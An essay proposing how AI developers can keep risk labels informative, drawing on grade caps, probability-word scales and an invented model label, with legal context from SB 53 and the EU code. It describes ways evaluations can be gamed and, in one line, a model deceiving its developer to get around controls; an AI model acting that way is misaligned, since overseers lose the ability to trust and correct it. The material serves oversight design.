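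The cap is already changing how some teachers grade, because the dean has urged them to follow it a year early. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026) reports that all but two of 152 courses in theatre, music and art would have exceeded the limit in 2024–25. Peter Simpson, who teaches acting through movement, now gives more weight to weekly writing, attendance and punctuality, because they make it easier to explain why a student got a B. He doesn't yet know how he will grade a gifted performer who does badly on them. The cap may widen the spread of grades in these courses, but it would also change what the grades measure.

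Other teachers are considering pass/fail grading, which the policy allows as a way to avoid the cap. A pass on a student's transcript would contain less information than an inflated letter grade. AI developers could avoid a limit on "low" labels in the same way, by leaving some of their models unlabelled.

The editorial board of Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argued in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that using caps also confuses a common standard with a common distribution. In the board's view, students in the most selective courses have already distinguished themselves by getting in, so denying most of them an A makes little sense. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*, defends the cap as an imperfect response to a trend that would have made grades meaningless. In Harvard's philosophy courses, the share of A's had risen from 30% to 66% in ten years.

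The editorial's objection is stronger for AI risk than for grades. An employer often wants to know which applicant is best, so a relative grade can be useful. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI model needs to know whether that model is safe enough. A cap on "low" labels would force a developer with five safe models to call some of them risky, and if all five were dangerous, the developer could still call one "low".

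Other universities haven't yet followed Harvard. The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026) reported in September that Princeton had taken no new position. Yale was considering a cap in November, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). Employers who don't know about Harvard's cap may undervalue a B+ from there. If only one developer adopted stricter risk labels, its models would similarly look more dangerous than its competitors'.

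### Giving words a numerical meaning

In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and was alarmed to find that an official who read the report had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

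In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as about 75%, give or take 12 points, for "probable". Many colleagues resisted, and American intelligence agencies adopted a common scale only much later. It is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose 2015 version gives a range for each of seven terms. It also forbids analysts to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence, since readers easily mix them up. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, has a scale of its own:

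| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

The same words can therefore mean different things in two official systems. When Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely", someone used to intelligence reports might read this as a chance of up to 20%, and a climate scientist might read it as up to 10%.

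Defining probability words helps only if readers use the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one expressed. The volunteers' estimates for both "very likely" and "very unlikely" were closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied with their views on climate change. Putting the numbers next to the words in the sentence brought estimates closer to the intended ranges and reduced the differences between people. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

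Numeric ranges help readers more when they are printed beside the phrase. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the scale in Directive 203 on 924 people. With no numbers, 32% of interpretations matched the directive. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", though about a third of interpretations still didn't match. Letting readers click for a table or hover over a phrase to see the range produced no substantial improvement. Most readers of a system card probably won't consult a glossary either.

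Readers tend to move estimates towards 50%, so they may take "very unlikely" less literally than the developer hopes. This could partly offset inflation in AI risk labels, but only by accident, and it would also lead readers to overestimate risks that a developer had described honestly.

Printing a number stops a developer from quietly changing what a word means, but the developer can still choose too low a number, so someone has to compare the numbers with what happens. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate but somewhat too cautious: events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had predicted. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. The intelligence scale also stops at 1%, and a 1% chance of catastrophe is far worse than a 0.01% chance.

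### Which remedies have the best evidence

Printing numbers beside words is the remedy with the strongest support. Several randomized experiments, including one in many countries, found that it helps readers understand what the writer meant. It can make even a single label clearer. Checking whether the numbers are right is much harder, and requires many forecasts whose outcomes arrive soon enough to be tallied.

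The evidence for resetting a scale is weaker because the main experiment used imaginary purchases, though it randomly assigned people to the labels. A reset requires a measurement that stays comparable when the labels change, but not many cases or frequent outcomes. AI developers often lack such a measurement because they keep replacing their tests.

Caps can reduce the number of flattering labels, as Wellesley's did, but it is less clear whether readers learn more from the labels that remain. Harvard's cap has not started, and Princeton's did not last. A percentage cap also needs many cases to make sense, and a developer that releases a handful of major models a year doesn't have enough.

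Publishing the norm has the weakest record as a remedy, even though Cornell's data are the most extensive. Those data mainly document a harmful side effect, and the published research doesn't test what would have happened if only employers had seen the medians. "Buy" ratings fell sharply around the time brokers published their distributions, but other reforms took effect at the same time. A norm also needs many cases to be meaningful. If a developer has rated two models "low" and two "moderate", the label on its next release will determine which is typical.

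## Writing AI risk labels that stay informative

A developer can make drift much easier to see by putting more on a label than a single word. The nine steps below describe what to add. An auditor or regulator could also ask for these additions.

Heron 2 is an invented model. Its equally invented developer rates hacking ability as Low, Moderate, High or Extreme, and the full label looks like this:

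| Heron 2, cybersecurity | 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Version of 1 March 2027 |
| Capability | High: completed 22 of 40 hacking tasks without help (High is 16 to 27) |
| Safeguards | Strong: in 100 hours, an outside team got forbidden help with 1 of 20 tasks (Strong is 0 to 2) |
| Residual risk | Low (0.1–1%): a 0.4% chance of contributing within a year to a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion; plausible range 0.06–3% |
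| Basis for the capability label | A finding, not a precaution |
| All 12 models tested in two years | 1 Low, 2 Moderate, 9 High, 0 Extreme (8 released, 3 internal, 1 withheld) |
| Near misses in the past year | 6 |
| Outside ratings of capability | 2 reviewers chose High, 1 chose Moderate |
| What High requires | Outside attack on the safeguards before release: done 10 February. Monitoring of all use as an agent: running since 20 February |
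| Forecasts for the next year | A 10% chance for each of 40 listed failures, such as a monitoring outage of more than a day |

A customer in a hurry can read the capability, safeguards and residual risk lines and stop there.

### 1. Label capability, safeguards and residual risk separately

Heron 2 has three labels because a model can be very good at hacking and still pose little risk. Anthropic already covers all three subjects in its Risk Reports. Its policy calls for evidence of what each model can do, an account of the safeguards and how well they work, and an analysis of "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Three short labels at the top of each report would save readers from searching a long document for this information.

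Residual risk is the hardest of the three to rate, because the developer has to estimate what attackers will try as well as what the model can do. A developer that can't make the estimate should write "not estimated" instead of leaving the line out.

Marketing staff could quote whichever part of the label suits the audience, such as "High" to a company buying a security tool and "Low" to a legislator. An auditor can catch this by comparing advertisements with the full label. A developer could also raise its safeguards rating every time capability rises, so that residual risk always stays Low. The rating would then improve even though outside teams broke through the safeguards as often as before.

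### 2. Define each tier by observable results and a probability range

A "high" label should mean that the model did something an outsider could observe, such as completing 22 tasks. Residual risk can't be observed this way, so the developer gives the probability of a specified event within a specified period. An early template that METR wrote for the EU's code of practice on AI uses both kinds of evidence, basing its "unacceptable" tier on test results, descriptions of how harm could occur, the scale and probability of that harm, and a safety margin for uncertainty. The experiments with intelligence and climate reports found that printing the probability range next to the word also helps readers.

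The 0.4% for Heron 2 comes from multiplying three estimates. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a capable group tries to use the model for a major attack within the year, a 10% chance that such a group gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that the attack then succeeds and costs more than $1 billion. If the developer publishes all three, a reader can accept two and dispute the third. But making the estimates takes expert time, and publishing them gives critics a number to quote if something goes wrong.

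A developer that wants a low capability rating can test its model with poor tools or little computing power. Outside testers can reveal this by using better tools. If the same model then completed 30 tasks instead of 22, its rating would be Extreme. A developer that wants a high rating for its advertising can train the model on the published tasks, so testers also need a secret set. If Heron 2 completed 22 of the 40 published tasks but only 12 of 40 equally hard secret ones, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

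The event can also be defined too narrowly. If the developer counts only attacks in which the model carried out every step unaided, the probability will be tiny and of little use. Readers can see this if the label includes the definition.

### 3. Attach the definition's date to the label

Adding a date to a label takes almost no effort, and someone who sees "High (March 2027)" beside "High (March 2028)" knows that "High" may not mean the same thing in both. But Zhu found developers replacing files without giving them a new version label, so a date can be misleading. The developer should also publish a cryptographic hash of each version, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if even one character of the file is altered. Anyone who kept the old hash can then detect an unannounced edit.

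A developer could still leave the definition unchanged but edit an undated document that the definition depends on, such as the test instructions. An auditor should therefore check that the dated text includes everything a rater needs.

### 4. When a definition changes, publish old and new ratings together

After a label's definition changes, the developer should rate its models under both the old and new definitions for at least a year and at least four major models. This spares auditors most of the work of re-rating old cases by hand, but the developer has to keep running the old tests, which takes staff and computing time. The refrigerator experiment suggests that the short label should carry only the new rating, though the full label can give both.

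Frequent small changes to a label's definition are harder to catch than one large change. To expose them, the developer can keep ten old models as a reference set and re-rate all ten whenever the definition changes. Suppose eight are rated High under the first definition, then seven, six and five after three successive changes. Each change looked minor, but together they removed three High ratings though the models hadn't changed. If the developer drops a model whose rating is inconvenient from the reference set, the auditor should ask why.

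### 5. Publish all the labels, including those for internal and withheld models

Brokers could alter their published distributions by dropping coverage of some stocks. The Heron label prevents a similar omission by counting every model the developer tested, including the three it used only internally and the one it withheld. The label also gives the number of near misses, or incidents in which a safeguard failed but nobody suffered serious harm.

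These figures show competitors how many unreleased models a company has. If that is too sensitive, the company could give the figures to a regulator immediately and publish them six months later.

A developer could pad the list with ten small variants of a model labelled Low, so an auditor should count each family of models once. The developer could also avoid labelling a withheld model by never finishing its assessment, in which case it would have more large training runs than labels.

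A low count of near misses may mean that the safeguards work or that staff don't report failures. A tester can check by causing harmless failures on purpose and counting how many staff record. If staff record 6 of 20 planted failures, they probably record about 30% of real ones, so a label that lists 6 real near misses suggests that about 20 took place.

### 6. Have outsiders re-rate a sample without seeing the company's label

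Anthropic's policy is to send outside reviewers its own Risk Report, so they know the company's verdict before they form theirs. METR's reviews of Anthropic have worked this way. Reviewers could instead receive the model, the test results and the definitions, and submit a rating before they see the company's. Changing the order takes little effort, but giving outsiders enough access to reach their own view takes weeks of expert time and exposes company secrets. A developer with only four major models a year could have outsiders re-rate all of them.

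The results need careful reading, because two raters who use the same label for nearly everything will usually agree by luck. Suppose a developer and a reviewer each call 90% of models "low", choosing at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

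If the two agree on 85% of models, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 85% agreement is only slightly better than chance here.

The developer can also hire a lenient reviewer or restrict what the reviewer examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter standards, but the scenario is realistic. Several reviewers should rate some of the same models so that lenient reviewers can be identified. Someone other than the developer's management should also have a say in choosing reviewers. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has to approve the choice of reviewer.

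### 7. Split a crowded tier and keep an empty one at the top

Nine of the twelve models on the Heron label are High. If the developer splits that tier at 22 tasks, five models become High 1 and four become High 2, the more severe tier. The entropy of the labels rises from 1.04 to 1.78 bits. The developer should decide in advance when to split a tier, for example when more than half of its last ten or more models share it.

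The Extreme label stays unused, so it is still available for a more dangerous model. A later template for the EU code (METR, 2025) includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. A developer that fills it in has to define a tier its models haven't reached and estimate when they might reach it.

Each split makes new labels harder to compare with old ones and requires readers to learn a new scale. A split also helps only if the test is precise enough to tell the new labels apart. If the same model's score varies by three tasks from one run to the next, the difference between 21 and 23 means little.

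A developer could split a crowded "High" tier in a way that flatters its own models. It could call the lower half "Elevated", so both halves should keep the word "High". It could also draw the line just above its best-selling model. An auditor can check for this by comparing the line with the models' scores, since a neutral line would fall near the middle of the tier. The developer could also define the top tier so that no model could plausibly reach it. OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical in cybersecurity, which covered "all software projects", came close to this, probably by mistake.

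### 8. Log what each label required and what the developer did

The log should give a date, a responsible person and evidence for each duty. Anthropic already does part of this. It says in its policy that it will either keep its practices in line with what it describes in a Risk Report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Roughly once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, though not of whether the results were good.

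California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so honestly logging a failure could create evidence of a violation. A developer may respond by writing duties too vague to break, such as "Monitor use as appropriate", which would leave it with no failures to log. A clean log therefore deserves scrutiny, especially if the same company reports near misses that its duties should have prevented.

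### 9. Score forecasts of frequent, lesser failures

Jailbreaks and monitoring outages are frequent enough to test a developer's probabilities. The developer can publish forecasts of such events and let an outsider score them a year later. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the developer forecasts *q*, the expected score is

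(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the developer does best by reporting what it really believes.

Suppose 10 of the 40 failures listed on the Heron label happen. The developer gave each a 10% chance, so it should have expected four. If its forecasts were right and the failures were independent, ten or more would happen only about one time in 200. The developer's Brier score is 0.21, and forecasting 25% for each failure would have improved it to 0.19.

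A developer can get an excellent score by forecasting a 1% chance of events that never happen. Outsiders should therefore choose most of the events to be forecast, and compare the developer's score with that of a simple rule such as repeating last year's rate. They should avoid outcomes the developer controls, such as how many accounts it suspends.

The most useful events to forecast are those that test part of the residual risk estimate. For example, forecasts about jailbreaks help test the estimated 10% chance that attackers get past Heron 2's safeguards, but not the chance that an attack then causes a billion dollars of damage. The main cost is probably paying outside experts to write and judge the questions.

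### The same label a year later

In March 2028 the developer splits the High tier and rates Heron 2 again. The model itself hasn't changed.

| Heron 2, cybersecurity, 1 March 2028 | Definitions of March 2027 | Definitions of March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High: 22 of 40 tasks | High 2: 22 of 40 tasks (High 2 is 22 to 27) |
| Safeguards | Partial: outside team got forbidden help with 4 of 20 tasks (Partial is 3 to 6) | Partial |
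| Residual risk | Moderate (1–10%): 1.6%, plausible range 0.2–11% | Moderate |
| Basis for the capability label | A finding | A finding |
| All 14 models tested in two years | 1 Low, 2 Moderate, 11 High, 0 Extreme | 1 Low, 2 Moderate, 6 High 1, 5 High 2, 0 Extreme |
| Near misses in the past year | 15 | 15 |
| Outside ratings of capability | 3 reviewers chose High | 2 chose High 2, 1 chose High 1 |
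| What the label required | Monitoring of all use as an agent: failed for three days in August 2027 | Also limits on access: in force since 12 January 2028 |
| Last year's forecasts | 10 of 40 failures happened, 4 expected; Brier score 0.21 | Same |

Someone who saw only the short labels change from High, Strong and Low to High 2, Partial and Moderate might conclude that the model had become more capable. The full label shows that the capability score is still 22, so the capability label changed only because its tier was redefined. The safeguards and residual risk labels got worse under both sets of definitions, so new evidence must be the reason. After the outside team succeeded, the developer raised its estimate of the chance that attackers get past the safeguards from 10% to 40%, which quadrupled the estimated overall risk.

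### Fixed definitions age quickly

Anthropic has made this objection from experience. When it stopped using tests specified in advance, it said that such tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. It later called a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

These are good reasons to revise definitions, but they don't justify revising them without a comparison. The nine steps let a developer change a definition whenever it likes, provided it runs two tests for a while. Some parts of a definition also stay useful longer than others. A cyberattack that costs over $1 billion will still be worth worrying about when models can complete all 40 of today's tasks, so the developer can replace the tasks and keep the event.

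The objection does hold for new kinds of danger. If models develop an ability that nobody had thought to test, the developer can't compare it with anything in the old definition and has to start a new series.

### Numbers suggest false precision

An estimate of 0.4% sounds more exact than it is. Suppose each of the three estimates multiplied to get it could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the result could typically be off by a factor of about seven either way, which gives the range of 0.06% to 3% on the label. If all three estimates are too high, or all three too low, the result could be off by a factor of 27.

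The word "low" hides the same uncertainty, whereas a range lets readers see that Heron 2 might belong in the Moderate tier. The developer may fear legal trouble if its number turns out wrong. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. An honest estimate published with its reasoning should usually qualify for that exemption.

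Competent people may disagree by a factor of a thousand about how likely some risks are, perhaps including the risk that a model is hiding its aims. In such cases, "not estimated" is more informative than an invented figure, and the developer can still report what its tests found.

### Costly tiers invite shading

According to GovAI, Anthropic made a similar point about its own former policy. The company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

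Spreading the issuer's loss over several tiers makes mislabeling less serious, but not necessarily less common. In the earlier worked example, the issuer lost 5 units by giving a harsh label, so it mislabeled every case from 60 to 70, or 10% of all cases. Suppose there are five tiers, beginning at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and the issuer loses 1 more unit at each. It now mislabels only the cases within two points above each boundary. That is still 10% of cases, but each label is only one tier too mild, so a reader who takes it literally makes a smaller mistake.

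Secret tasks and blind re-rating make it harder to skew ratings. A developer could also remove the incentive to skew them by attaching no duties to its labels, as Anthropic largely has, but readers would then know less about what the developer will do. It seems better to keep the duties and have people who aren't burdened by them assign the labels.

### Which existing rules could carry the steps

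No current rule requires all nine steps. The table shows where each one comes from and which rule comes closest to it.

| Step | Origin | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate labels | Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's 2023 scale; the three-line format is proposed here | SB 53's release reports |
| 2. Results and probabilities | METR's early template | SB 53 and the EU code |
| 3. Dated definitions | Proposed here | SB 53's rule on changes |
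| 4. Old and new ratings together | Proposed here | None |
| 5. All labels and near misses | Proposed here, after the brokers' tables | SB 53's incident reports, in part |
| 6. Blind re-rating | Outside review is existing practice; blinding is proposed here | The White House accord, if companies widen the auditors' task |
| 7. Splitting tiers | Proposed here, after the EU energy label; the higher tier follows METR's later template | The EU code, in part |
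| 8. Log of duties | Anthropic's reporting of deviations; a log for each label is proposed here | The accord and SB 53 |
| 9. Scored forecasts | Proposed here, after the study of Canadian intelligence forecasts | None |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA, these developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". If they make a material change to their framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, they must summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer could meet several of these requirements with a label like Heron 2's.

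The law is weaker on near misses. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Starting in January 2027, a state office will publish yearly totals of incidents it has reviewed, but the individual reports will stay confidential. An analysis by the California Assembly lists other concessions made before the bill passed, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also notes that the public can no longer see risk assessments of models used internally.

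The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks verification", so blind re-rating would need another basis. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so any large developer that wrote the nine steps into its framework would be legally bound to follow them. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

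Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the EU code to meet their obligations under the AI Act, as the code's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that, before they release a model, developers who follow the code must compare each risk with tiers they set in advance. The text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also stresses the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work. That supports updating a safeguards label after release, as Heron 2's developer did.

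Outside auditors are the newest opportunity to keep risk labels informative. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

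Under the accord behind the pledges, auditors are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This assessment fits the log of duties well but doesn't cover whether a risk label is correct, so a company would have to add blind re-rating to the auditor's contract.

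Desai also objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. The companies could borrow from Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue.

The six companies have also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Separate labels, dated definitions and a log of duties need no new tests, so they could be ready by then.
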